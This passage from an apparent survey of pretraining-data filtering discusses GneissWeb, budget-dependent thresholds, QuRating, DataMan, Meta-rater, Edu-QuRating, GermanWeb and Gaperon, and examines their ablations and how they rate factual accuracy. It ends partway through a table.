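To build *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), IBM started from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and aimed to keep about 10 trillion for the first, longest stage of training. It removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, then applied four filters, two of which were fastText classifiers. One classifier came from DCLM, and IBM trained the other on 400,000 documents. The good examples were 190,000 synthetic textbooks, stories and articles, and 10,000 web pages that a teacher model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. The bad examples were pages rated 2 or less.

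The next filter measures how hard a text is to read. It uses the McAlpine EFLAW formula, designed for readers who have learned English as a foreign language:

score = (words + words of at most three letters) / sentences

"The comet will be back in 2061" has seven words, three of them short, so it scores 10. Long sentences score higher, and the filter removes pages whose scores are too high.

The last filter divides a page's number of tokens by its number of characters. This ratio is fairly steady in ordinary English prose. Strings of codes or garbled characters produce unusually many tokens for their length, and some repetitive text produces unusually few. The filter removes pages at both extremes.

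A fixed limit on difficulty would remove many good scientific and medical pages, so IBM trained four more classifiers to recognise pages about science, education, technology and health. Pages on these subjects get more lenient limits on readability and token ratio. IBM also tried extending the lenient limits to news, politics and finance, but benchmark scores fell. A careful political analysis therefore faces a stricter readability test than a medical paper with equally long sentences.

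Used alone, the readability filter raised the average score of small models from 51.9 to 53.2, and the token filter raised it to 52.8. Emami Gohari and colleagues then compared five rules for combining the filters. For each rule, they adjusted the fastText thresholds to keep at least 10 trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The uncertainties are standard deviations over three models, each trained on a different random sample. In the table, "text checks" means the readability and token filters.

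| A page must pass | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further filter (FineWeb) | 50.74 ± 0.39 |
| Either fastText classifier and both text checks | 51.18 ± 0.53 |
| Any two of: either fastText classifier, readability, token ratio | 51.19 ± 0.17 |
| Either fastText classifier, or both text checks | 51.06 ± 0.11 |
| Both fastText classifiers and at least one text check | 51.29 ± 0.05 |
| Either fastText classifier and at least one text check (chosen for GneissWeb) | 51.66 ± 0.19 |

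IBM chose the rule with the highest score, but that rule's lead may be noise. With three models per rule, the standard error of the gap between two averages is √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/3), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. For the best two rules this is √((0.19² + 0.05²)/3) = 0.11, so the gap of 0.37 is 3.3 standard errors. Standard deviations estimated from three runs are very uncertain, and a t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.07, much higher than 3.3 standard errors would normally give. The chosen rule's lead over two of the others is significant at the usual 5% level, but not after correcting for four comparisons. The other four rules are within 0.23 points of one another, too close to rank with these data.

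A larger test gave a similar result. IBM trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of text filtered by the chosen rule, or of text filtered by the rule that requires both text checks. The chosen rule scored 63.09 ± 0.10 and the other rule 62.65 ± 0.37, a gap of only two standard errors. Both scored well above FineWeb, at 61.05 ± 0.25. Filtering clearly helped, but the choice of rule made little difference once the thresholds were set to keep the same amount of text.

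Corpora with stricter filters did as well as GneissWeb or better. In runs of 350 billion tokens with 1.4-billion-parameter models, GneissWeb scored 58.40 ± 0.19, FineWeb-Edu 58.44 ± 0.14 and DCLM 61.36 ± 0.11. IBM argues that the stricter corpora are too small for the first stage of training a large model. That may be right, but the experiments did not test the long runs for which IBM designed GneissWeb, since 350 billion tokens is less than a tenth of DCLM.

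### Why the best threshold depends on the training budget

A strict filter is cheap when a developer needs little text and expensive when the developer needs a lot. Suppose that a run needs *T* tokens of web text, that *U* unique tokens are available before quality filtering, and that the model can read the same text up to *E* times without much harm. The smallest share of text that the filter can keep is then

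*k* = *T* / (*E* × *U*).

Fang and colleagues build on work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repetition does little harm up to about four passes, so *E* = 4 is a reasonable start. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique original tokens. NVIDIA's short runs needed 0.73 trillion tokens of web text, which gives *k* = 0.73 / (4 × 4.4), or about 4%, so the best third of the high-quality level would have been enough. The long run needed 7.2 trillion, which gives 41% and requires a good deal of medium-quality text. The same run would have needed about seven passes over DCLM's trillion unique tokens, or 36 over FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion.

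How much repeated data harms a model depends on how developers train it. Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM, using either text that was all different or a smaller set repeated to reach the same total. With the standard settings, the average score fell from 55.0 for a single pass to 48.9 for ten passes. Much of that loss came from overfitting. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's internal values towards zero during training, reduced the loss and raised the score for ten passes to 52.3.

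This was better than one pass over RefinedWeb, the corpus ten times as large from which DCLM's classifier had picked its pages. If ten passes are acceptable, the long run in the example could use the top 16% of the text instead of the top 41%. Fang and colleagues caution that with much more compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat a very large number of passes over DCLM.

Larger training runs may benefit from looser filters even when no text has to repeat. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, fitted trends to more than 500 models. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% for runs of 10²⁰ computing operations to 30% for 10²³, though the 30% is an extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10²². One possible reason for the rise is that a larger model has room for more varied text.

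Other researchers at Apple found no such pattern in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The best threshold varied with the benchmark, the examples of good text and the amount of compute, with no clear trend once they allowed for noise. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and would have used roughly 10²¹ operations, so the researchers may have missed a trend that appears only at larger scales.

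Mohri and colleagues go furthest and expect unfiltered text to give better results eventually. How soon depends heavily on the amount of text. Their billion-parameter model did better with raw text than with RefinedWeb's filters after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, but needed about three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Their estimate for a pool of 240 trillion tokens is therefore as high as 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs to date. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited. A developer who wants better benchmark results from a run of today's size has reason to loosen the filter but little reason yet to remove it.

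### Do benchmark gains show that the text is better?

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) challenges what developers often assume, that a classifier improves a model by finding web pages similar to the examples of good text. If so, a model trained on the filtered pages should also get better at predicting the good text itself. The researchers tested this with 350-million-parameter models, using several sets of good examples and filters of varying strictness.

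As the filter became stricter, models generally answered school science questions more accurately. They predicted the good text better at first and then worse for every set except the one made up of questions from the benchmark itself. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the good text less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

This happens because the score, like that of GPT-3's filter, depends on the ordinary web as well as the good text. A page can score highly because it is unusual for the web, even if it is not typical of the good text. To test this, the researchers divided one set of good examples into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top part was also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

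Sometimes the classifier learns a feature unrelated to quality. One set of good examples contained mostly short texts, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to short web pages.

Several ablations fit this account. In the DCLM team's test, a mix in which Wikipedia articles, books, scientific papers and some code made up one third of the text lowered the Core score from 31.1 to 29.9, although similar mixes improved three less strictly filtered corpora. If DCLM's filter were only a substitute for scarce good text, adding these sources should have helped. In NVIDIA's comparison, filters that chose mostly different pages gave similar average scores, so successful filters do not seem to need to find the same kind of good page.

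Part of the gains comes from fitting the filters to the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. It reached the same accuracy as DCLM with less than half the compute, but models trained this way were weaker outside the tests it targeted. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat those trained with existing filters on the original ten tests, so some of the benefit was general. GneissWeb's gains also depend on the choice of benchmarks, though to a lesser degree. It led FineWeb by 2.1 points on the 11 benchmarks that IBM used to design the filters, and by 1.5 points on a broader set of 20.

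There is also evidence that filtering can improve language modelling in general, not only test scores. When Mohri and colleagues trained models with limited compute, filtering helped the models predict text from three cleaner corpora, none of which supplied the good examples for DCLM's classifier. It can do so even if it makes a model worse at predicting the examples used to train the classifier. The reports on DCLM, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb rely mainly on benchmark accuracy, which cannot separate these effects.

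### When a filter makes a model's answers more accurate

Large models cope surprisingly well with garbled text. Mohri and colleagues found that random strings of letters added to the training data did less harm to larger models. Pages with all their words in random order even helped the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together. But the researchers expect that if enough pages name Copenhagen as the capital of France, the model will learn that falsehood.

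They use a simple model of learning to work out when a filter would help. In this model, every training example that resembles a question counts as a vote for the answer it contains, and closer examples count for more. Let *p* be the share of votes for the correct answer before filtering. Let *r* be the fraction of incorrect votes that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct votes that it keeps. After filtering, the correct answer has a share of

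*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

The share rises only if *r* is below 1, meaning the filter removes a larger fraction of the false statements than of the true ones. If it removes 90% of both, the share stays the same.

Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. On astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it, so *p* is about 94% if all pages count equally. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the incorrect ones has *r* = 0.5 and raises the share of correct pages to 97%. If the filter instead keeps 5% of the correct pages and 10% of the incorrect ones, perhaps because the false pages are better written, the share falls to 88%.

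These questions have settled textbook answers, but *p* could be much lower for a subject on which propaganda or hoaxes outnumber accurate reports, and a good value of *r* would matter more there. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter gave reliable and unreliable news almost the same scores, which suggests that *r* was close to 1 for news. NVIDIA and IBM did not measure *r* for their combined filters.

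## Meta-rater and Edu-QuRating, which score many dimensions of quality

Most of the scorers in Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb measure how educational a page is or how closely it resembles good instructions. Other developers split quality into more dimensions, such as reasoning, fluency and engagement, and score every page on each. Meta-rater combines 25 scores using weights learned from small test models. Edu-QuRating keeps the pages that score above the median on three dimensions, including factual accuracy. Both methods raised benchmark scores by a few points at most. Edu-QuRating's developers compared its accuracy scores only with the judgments of the language model used to train the scorer, so it is unknown how well the scores reflect whether a page is factually accurate.

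### Rating pages in pairs or one at a time

Both methods build on *QuRating* (2024), by Wettig, Gupta and colleagues. They showed a teacher model, GPT-3.5-turbo, two passages at a time and asked it one of four questions: which text has the more polished and beautiful style, which contains more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which takes more expertise to understand.

Wettig and colleagues used pairs because the teacher compared texts more reliably than it graded them. In a small test, they ranked ten documents by writing style. The teacher's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.79 when it compared pairs, and at 0.61 when it gave each document a mark from 1 to 10.

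A filter needs a score for each page, however, so the comparisons have to become numbers. QuRating does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If pages A and B have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the probability that the teacher prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

If two pages have equal scores, the teacher has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A page that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a page that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. The researchers collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each question and trained a scorer with 1.3 billion parameters to assign scores that reproduce them. The trained model scores one page at a time, and the differences between its scores predicted the teacher's choice in over 93% of new pairs.

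The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank pages, but no particular score means that a page is "good enough" or "true".

To test the four scores, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from a corpus of 260 billion. They either took only the highest-scoring pages or drew pages at random with a probability proportional to e^(*s*/τ), where *s* is the page's score. With τ = 2, a page that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests.

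| Selected for | Highest scores only | Random draw, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Mix of all four | not tested | 45.7 |

A model trained on randomly chosen pages scored 44.9, or 46.8 with 50% more text. Selecting pages for educational value therefore raised the score almost as much as adding 50% more random text. Mixing the four selections gave a lower score than selecting for educational value alone, so using more dimensions does not automatically improve a filter.

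In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) returned to rating documents one at a time. They asked GPT-4 why some documents were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict, and turned its explanations into 13 criteria and an overall score, each rated from 1 to 5. They then had GPT-4 rate about 357,000 documents and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reproduce the ratings. They argue that comparing pairs requires too many comparisons, because *N* documents form *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs. That overstates the number QuRating needs, because it compares only a sample of the pairs. They also point out that comparing two documents of nearly equal quality forces a choice between them, even if both are acceptable.

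In their tests, training on text with an overall score of 5 gave an average accuracy of 49.1, and training on text with a score of 1 gave 38.4. Selecting by any of the other 13 criteria gave between 46.9 and 48.7, above everything in the QuRating table. The comparison may not be fair, though. The accuracy figures for all the rival methods exactly match those in *QuRating*, which suggests that Peng and colleagues reused the older models, whose training text came from a smaller pool. DataMan also balances its selection across 15 subject areas. Even selecting text that doesn't mix languages raised the average by 3.3 points over random selection, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with the individual criteria.

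### How Meta-rater learns its weights

QuRating's simple mix gave its four scores equal shares. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, instead looked for the best weights by experiment. They computed 25 scores for every page of SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus of 627 billion tokens:

| Type | Scores | Total weight in the final formula |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counts (11) | Words; sentences; average word length; share of distinct words; variety of vocabulary; share of words without letters; capitals; digits; lines with closing punctuation; share of text taken up by the commonest two-word phrase; the same for three words | 46.6% |
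| Similarity to trusted text (3) | Books; Wikipedia; mathematics | 13.3% |
| Trained scorers (11) | QuRating's four; FineWeb-Edu's educational value; advertising; fluency; professionalism; readability; reasoning; cleanliness | 40.4% |

The last four scorers were new. They are small models trained on ratings from 0 to 5 that Llama 3.3 70B gave to pages. Measured against Llama's ratings, they reached F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 87% to 92%.

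A page's total score is a weighted sum, *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*₂₅*q*₂₅, where each *q* is a score and each *w* its weight. Meta-rater finds the weights as follows:

1. Draw 25 random weights and compute the weighted sum for every page.
2. Select the pages with the highest sums.
3. Train a small "proxy" model, with 18 million parameters, on those pages.
4. Measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts a fixed set of validation text.
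5. Repeat these steps until there are 256 sets of weights, each with its loss.
6. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights. Meta-rater uses LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore capture effects that are not straight lines.
7. Predict the loss for a much larger number of weightings, without training any more models, and average the weightings with the lowest predictions.

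The proxy models took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Producing the scores took 1.4 times as much compute as that training run, although other developers can reuse them.

Using more proxy models raised the final model's average score, from about 45.9 with 128 proxies to 47.0 with 256 and 47.3 with 512. The size of the proxies mattered less, since those with 46 million parameters led to a selection that overlapped by 94.6% with the original one.

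Zhuang and colleagues then trained larger models on the selected text and on randomly chosen text, and averaged their accuracy over eight tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Random selection | Meta-rater | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 43.78 | 47.01 | 3.23 |
| 3.3 billion | 100 billion | 52.98 | 54.71 | 1.73 |
| 7.2 billion | 150 billion | 52.12 | 55.24 | 3.12 |

The published average for random selection at 7.2 billion parameters seems to be wrong, because the results for the three groups of tests imply 52.88. That would reduce the gain to 2.36 points. With either average, the advantage over random selection persists in larger models but does not clearly grow.

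The advantage over a good single score is smaller. At 1.3 billion parameters, selecting data by QuRating's educational value score alone gave 46.16, so the other 24 scores and the learned weights added 0.85 points. The two larger models were compared only with random selection.

Simpler ways of combining the scores did worse. A plain average of all 25 gave 44.65. An AND rule on the four new scores gave 45.17, compared with 46.35 for learned weights on the same four. With 11 or 25 scores, the AND rule left too little text to train on.

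### What the learned weights mean

QuRating's educational value score received the largest weight, 5.64%. FineWeb-Edu's score and the share of words without letters followed at 4.93% each, and facts and trivia came fifth at 4.77%. Reasoning received 4.44%. The smallest weights went to cleanliness (1.17%), average word length (0.65%) and writing style (0.05%).

Where equal weighting would give each of the 25 scores 4%, Meta-rater gave 22 of them similar weights, between 3.7% and 5.6%, and the other three almost none. The differences among the 22 probably mean little, since the regression estimated the effects of 25 weights from only 256 results, and averaging several good weightings reduces the differences further.

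Surprisingly, weights so close to equal did much better than a plain average. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the plain average's poor result to differences in the scores' distributions. For example, a word count can run into the hundreds of thousands, while FineWeb-Edu's score stops at 5. If differences in scale are the main problem, putting all the scores on a common scale might achieve much of the gain without any proxy models.

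A score that is useful on its own can still receive a small weight, because other scores may already supply the same information. In the same experiments, selecting by writing style alone gave an average of 45.83, two points above random selection. Selecting by required expertise alone gave only 45.29, yet that score received a weight of 3.73%.

The regression is also used to minimize loss on the validation text, which is different from improving accuracy on tests. In QuRating's experiments with four quality scores, sampling pages by writing style produced the model that best predicted held-out text, but it hardly improved test accuracy. Neither low loss nor test accuracy directly measures whether the training data is true. If a falsehood is common on the web, a model that has learned it may predict ordinary web text slightly better.

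### When scores overlap

Several of Meta-rater's scores measure nearly the same thing. The three scores for similarity to trusted text correlate above 0.95 with one another, so they act almost like a single score with a weight of 13.3%, more than twice that of educational value. Word count, sentence count and variety of vocabulary are also closely related. The trained scorers overlap less, and their correlations with most of the other scores are below 0.6.

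He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, argue that overlap makes a selection too uniform. They had a GPT model rate documents on 11 dimensions:

- coherence, conciseness and spelling
- depth and richness of knowledge, reasoning, educational value and practical helpfulness
- difficulty
- factual accuracy and completeness.

When He and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on pages selected by score, the highest-scoring 100 billion tokens gave the worst results. Drawing the same amount from a wider range of scores worked better. The top-scoring pages were also more similar to one another, which the researchers believe explains the poor results.

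Their solution uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the 11 scores that varies most from page to page, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They trained a separate scorer for each of the first four combinations, or components, and filled a quarter of the training data with the top pages from each. The four selections overlapped by less than 2%.

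The resulting model averaged about 66% on five tests, compared with 63% for random selection. Selecting the pages with the highest average over the four components gave 60% at most. Using only the first component gave 57%, and adding the second, third and fourth raised the result each time. These experiments support selecting pages that are good in different ways, as Nemotron-CC does by judging each page on the highest of its three scores.

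Separating the scores this way makes the selection harder to interpret. The first component mostly reflects knowledge and difficulty. If it gives a positive weight to all 11 scores, every later component must give a negative weight to at least one, because the components are at right angles. A page can then rank near the top of a later component partly because it scored badly on something, possibly factual accuracy. A developer who wants to exclude inaccurate pages would need a separate threshold for accuracy.

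Another way to deal with overlap is to remove similar dimensions before scoring. For the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), a team at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin began with more than 60 possible labels, including knowledge density, reasoning density and fluency, and reduced them to 20, partly by checking how similar they were. Labels for content predicted data quality better than labels for format, and scores from 0 to 9 worked better than yes-or-no labels.

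The team combined the 20 labels in a weighted ranking and searched for text similar to a set of trusted examples. They kept 12.5 trillion tokens and repeated the best 6.5 trillion, for a total of 23 trillion tokens of training. The choice of dimensions affects what a model becomes good at. The team's ranking favoured reasoning over knowledge, and in a trial with a smaller model, saving more of the high-ranked text for later in training raised a score for school mathematics from 27.1 to 34.3, but MMLU only from 49.2 to 50.6.

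### Edu-QuRating's three thresholds

In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) asked what still distinguishes pages in a corpus that is already educational, using a version of FineWeb-Edu with further deduplication. For instance, a page can be engaging but wrong, or accurate but badly organised.

They kept QuRating's pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula but used a newer teacher, GPT-4.1-mini, and wrote 20 sets of criteria. Fourteen concern teaching children to read, and the other six cover educational material in general. Three of those six describe the level of a text, such as its suitability for primary schools. The researchers used the remaining three as measures of quality:

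- Factual accuracy covers correctness, precision, consistency and the absence of unsupported claims.
- Lesson engagement covers relatable examples, an inviting tone and memorable images.
- Pedagogical structure covers clear order, accessible language and well-chosen examples.

A 4-billion-parameter scorer trained on 200,000 comparisons rated 322.25 million documents. This took about 2,300 GPU-hours, or roughly 7,100 per billion documents, a rate between those of Essential-Web's labels and the largest propella-1 model.

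The filter keeps a document only if it is above the median on all three scores. If the scores were independent, 0.5³ = 12.5% of documents, or 40.3 million, would pass. If all three scores ranked the documents identically, 50%, or 161.1 million, would pass. The filter kept 51.94 million documents, or 16.12%, which is only about a tenth of the way from the figure for independent scores to the figure for identical rankings.

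The retention rate also gives a rough estimate of the correlations. If the three scores follow a joint normal distribution, the probability of being above the median on all of them is

1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃) / 4π,

where each ρ is the correlation between two of the scores. If the three correlations are equal, a retention rate of 16.12% implies ρ ≈ 0.15. A correlation of 0.5 would have kept 25% of the documents.

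The scores therefore overlap little on this corpus, and each threshold removes many pages that the other two would keep. But a single retention rate cannot show how the correlations differ between pairs of scores. For example, structure might correlate positively with accuracy while engagement correlates negatively with it. The correlations would probably be higher on the unfiltered web, because gibberish scores badly on every dimension and FineWeb-Edu's filter had already removed most of it.

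A median threshold also removes half the pages on each dimension, however good or bad they are. If 5% of the pages contained serious errors and the scorer ranked them all lowest, the accuracy threshold would remove them along with another 45% of the corpus that had no serious errors. If 70% of the pages contained serious errors, at least 20% of the corpus would be pages with serious errors that passed the threshold.

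To test the filter, Garrod and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. Web text made up 70% of every mixture, and the rest was mathematics and code. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Web text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.06% |
| Above the median on all three scores | 39.03% |
| Stricter on structure, looser on accuracy and engagement | 39.62% |
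| Half of the stricter selection, half DCLM | 39.61% |

The third row comes from a sampling mistake that set the thresholds at the 42nd percentile for accuracy, the 34th for engagement and the 70th for structure. The model trained on this mixture scored higher than the one trained with the intended rule, despite a looser accuracy threshold. With only one run per mixture, the difference could be due to chance.

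All three filtered mixtures did better than FineWeb-Edu overall. The clearest gains, of three to five points, were on a test of school science and a test of everyday common sense. Scores on MMLU and a harder version of it, the broadest tests of knowledge, hardly changed, so there is no sign there that the accuracy threshold helped the model learn more correct facts. The researchers did not test the three thresholds separately, so the accuracy threshold may not have contributed to the overall gain either.

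Garrod and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train a chatbot. Another language model then compared the trained chatbot's answers with the original model's on 73 teaching tasks. It judged the trained chatbot's answers to be better teaching in 78% of comparisons but better at following the instructions in only 41%, a result that recalls Goodhart's law. Adding a separate reward for format and instructions raised the instruction-following figure to 68%.

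### What a rating of factual accuracy measures

The teacher models in these studies judge a passage without looking anything up. They can compare its claims with what they learned in training and check whether it contradicts itself. They may also respond to signs of reliability such as exact figures, cautious wording and references, all of which a careful hoaxer can fake.

"Accuracy" also means different things in these studies. In DataMan it mostly means correct grammar, references and spelling. QuRating's facts and trivia score rises with the number of facts, whether or not they are true. The researchers included the word "trivia" because it helped the teacher pick out facts about niche subjects and fictional worlds.

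| Method | Score closest to truth | What the teacher judges | Check on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuRating, by Wettig and colleagues | Facts and trivia | How many facts a text contains, above all obscure ones | 92% agreement with the researchers' own choices in clear-cut cases |
| Meta-rater, by Zhuang and colleagues | Facts and trivia, from QuRating | As above | For the four new scores, the teacher's agreement with GPT-4 |
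| DataMan, by Peng and colleagues | Accuracy | Freedom from errors of grammar, reference and spelling | Over 95% agreement with five human raters on sets of 20 documents |
| Four-component method, by He and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Obvious errors that the teacher recognises | None reported |
| Edu-QuRating, by Garrod and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Correctness, precision, consistency and support for claims | Agreement with the teacher on new pairs |

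He and colleagues publish their full instructions for rating factual accuracy from 0 to 3. Under these instructions, the teacher should ignore facts it does not know and look only for obvious errors. A page gets the top mark if its verifiable claims contain no detectable errors. A page made up entirely of invented claims about a village council can therefore get full marks if the teacher has never encountered those claims.

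This instruction is sensible because if the teacher marked down everything unfamiliar, the filter would remove true pages on rare subjects, which are often the pages a model could learn most from. But it also means that a page can get a high mark either because its facts are right or because the teacher has no information about them.

Edu-QuRating is stricter about unsupported claims, and its scorer may treat some fiction as inaccurate. When the researchers scored teaching materials from outside the corpus, the factual accuracy scores for preschool materials formed two groups. The researchers suggest that the lower group might be fairy tales and other fantasy. The instructions used by He and colleagues explicitly allow imaginary facts in fiction.

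How much such a score can help depends on what the teacher knows. A filter helps only if the ratio *r* from the voting model of Mohri and colleagues is below 1. Suppose a scorer rejects 60% of false pages and 5% of true ones on a well-known subject. Then *r* = 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. If it rejects only 10% of false pages on an obscure or recent subject, and still 5% of true ones, *r* is 0.95 and the filter helps very little. The score would therefore be most effective on subjects where correct pages probably already outnumber false ones.

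Edu-QuRating's comparisons show only which of two passages the teacher considers more accurate, so one of two false passages can still win. The scorer also divides long documents into 512-token chunks and averages their scores. In a document with ten chunks, a chunk with a serious falsehood counts for only a tenth of the result.

Garrod and colleagues found that their scorer predicted the choice of its teacher, GPT-4.1-mini, in 91.7% of new pairs on average across the six general dimensions, and in at least 86% on each dimension. This shows that a small model can imitate GPT-4.1-mini well, but these percentages count the teacher's mistakes as correct answers.

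None of the five methods in the table has been compared with the findings of human fact-checkers or with an external database of facts. A direct test would score pairs of pages that differ only in whether a claim is true, like the two copies of the comet article with different dates, and count how often the true page scores higher. Including famous, obscure and recent subjects would also show where the teacher lacks the knowledge to tell true claims from false ones.

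## GermanWeb and Gaperon, which filter for grammar and good writing

Grammar is much easier to score than factual accuracy because scoring it doesn't require checking whether a sentence is true. The German company Aleph Alpha used grammar scorers, among others, to filter text for GermanWeb, a German corpus. Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, selected text for their Gaperon language models using a single score for writing quality, including grammar. Models trained on GermanWeb did better on German tests than models trained on FineWeb2, but Aleph Alpha did not test the effect of grammar filtering separately. Another language model rated the Gaperon models' writing as good, but they did worse on benchmarks than most models of similar size.

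### How GermanWeb's scorers learned grammar

In *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2025) labeled errors with a grammar checker, LanguageTool, instead of a teacher model. They ran one of its rules on 400,000 random German pages from FineWeb2. The rule flags words that do not agree, as in "der Haus" instead of "das Haus" (the house). They used 75,000 pages without such errors as good examples and 75,000 with at least one as bad examples.

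They trained two scorers on these pages, a fastText classifier and a version of BERT, a small neural network that processes words in context. On pages held back from training, fastText reached 63% precision and 63% recall, and BERT reached 67% precision and 66% recall. Both were right about roughly two pages in three, compared with one in two for guessing, since half the pages were good.

The labels may be part of the problem, because a single error makes a page of any length a bad example. If 1% of sentences contain an agreement error, a page of 10 sentences has a 10% chance of being labelled bad, and a page of 100 sentences has a 63% chance. A scorer can therefore do better than chance by preferring short pages. In GermanWeb's first version, the average page in the bottom quality group was nearly four times as long as in the top group, although the other scorers may have contributed to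 this. The top group held 16.5% of FineWeb2's German pages but only 6.9% of the bytes, while the bottom group held 33.8% of the pages and 54.8% of the bytes.

### How the scores place a page in a quality group

GermanWeb also has two "educational quality" scorers, trained on ratings by Mistral NeMo 12B. That model rated 600,000 pages from 1 to 5 on content, on language, and on spelling and grammar, and each page's score was the lowest of the three. The model was instructed to judge the quality of the German, with no mention of teaching, so these scores also partly measure grammar.

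Each page gets points from every scorer, and the total determines which of five quality groups it falls into. In a revised version of the paper, Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2026) changed the points and added two scorers that recognise instructions, conversations and exam questions.

| | Most points, 2025 | Most points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational quality, BERT | 3 | 3 |
| Educational quality, fastText | 3 | 2 |
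| Grammar, BERT | 2 | 3 |
| Grammar, fastText | 3 | 2 |
| Instructions, BERT | – | 6 |
| Instructions, fastText | – | 4 |
| Total available | 11 | 20 |
| Needed for the top group | 10 | 12 |

The 2025 rules worked much like an AND rule, because a page needed points from all four scorers to reach the top group. Without BERT's points for grammar, for example, a page could get at most 9. Under the 2026 rules, a page can get 15 points and enter the top group without passing either grammar scorer. A page with full marks for grammar and educational quality misses the top group if it does not resemble an instruction, because it gets only 10 points.

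### What the German training runs tested

The 2026 paper describes three parts of GermanWeb: 78 billion words that Aleph Alpha extracted from recent Common Crawl snapshots, 235 billion words from FineWeb2, and 329 billion words of synthetic text. Mistral NeMo produced the synthetic text by rewriting FineWeb2 pages, much as it did for Nemotron-CC.

Burns and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on about 84 billion tokens each, drawn from the Common Crawl part, the synthetic part, the top quality group from FineWeb2, or a random sample of German FineWeb2 pages. The first three all did better than the random sample when scores were averaged over a German translation of MMLU, school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Much of the synthetic text's lead came from the MMLU translation, while ordinary web pages seemed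 to work better for HellaSwag.

The tests with 8-billion-parameter models covered only GermanWeb's Common Crawl and synthetic parts. The Common Crawl part beat FineWeb2 after about 150 billion words of training, and the synthetic part beat it after 63 billion. The synthetic part also beat an equal mix of FineWeb2 and curated sources such as Wikipedia and books. GermanWeb had the higher average score in every comparison and lost on only one individual test.

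None of these runs isolates the effect of grammar. The 8-billion-parameter runs used two parts of GermanWeb, neither of which was selected by grammar score, and the improvement from synthetic text is separate from any effect of grammar. In the smaller run on the top quality group, grammar accounted for at most 5 of the 20 possible quality points. That run also included pages chosen by the instruction scorers, whose good examples included MMLU questions, so some of the gain may come from pages that resemble the test.

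The paper compares its selection with another from the same corpus, the top 10% of German FineWeb2 according to the classifier from *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. This comparison does not isolate the effect of grammar either, because the two selections differ in several ways. Isolating it would require an ablation with and without the grammar scores.

The runs also don't show whether filtering for grammar makes a model more truthful. Burns and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, only with the larger models because it gave no clear signal for the smaller ones.

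### How Gaperon scores good writing

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, wanted a filter that would not favour text resembling benchmarks, as they believed FineWeb-Edu's scorer did. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 250,000 French and 250,000 English web pages as low, medium or high quality, based on six criteria:

- factual reliability and use of credible sources
- clear explanations
- coherent organisation
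- correct grammar, and language that suits the audience
- depth of information
- usefulness to a general audience.

The teacher gave one label for all six criteria together, so grammar has no separate score. The researchers then trained XLM-R, a small multilingual model, to predict the labels. They report an F1 score of 75.11%. The table compares the model's predictions with the teacher's labels on 10,000 pages.

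| Teacher's label | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 922 | 463 | 77 |
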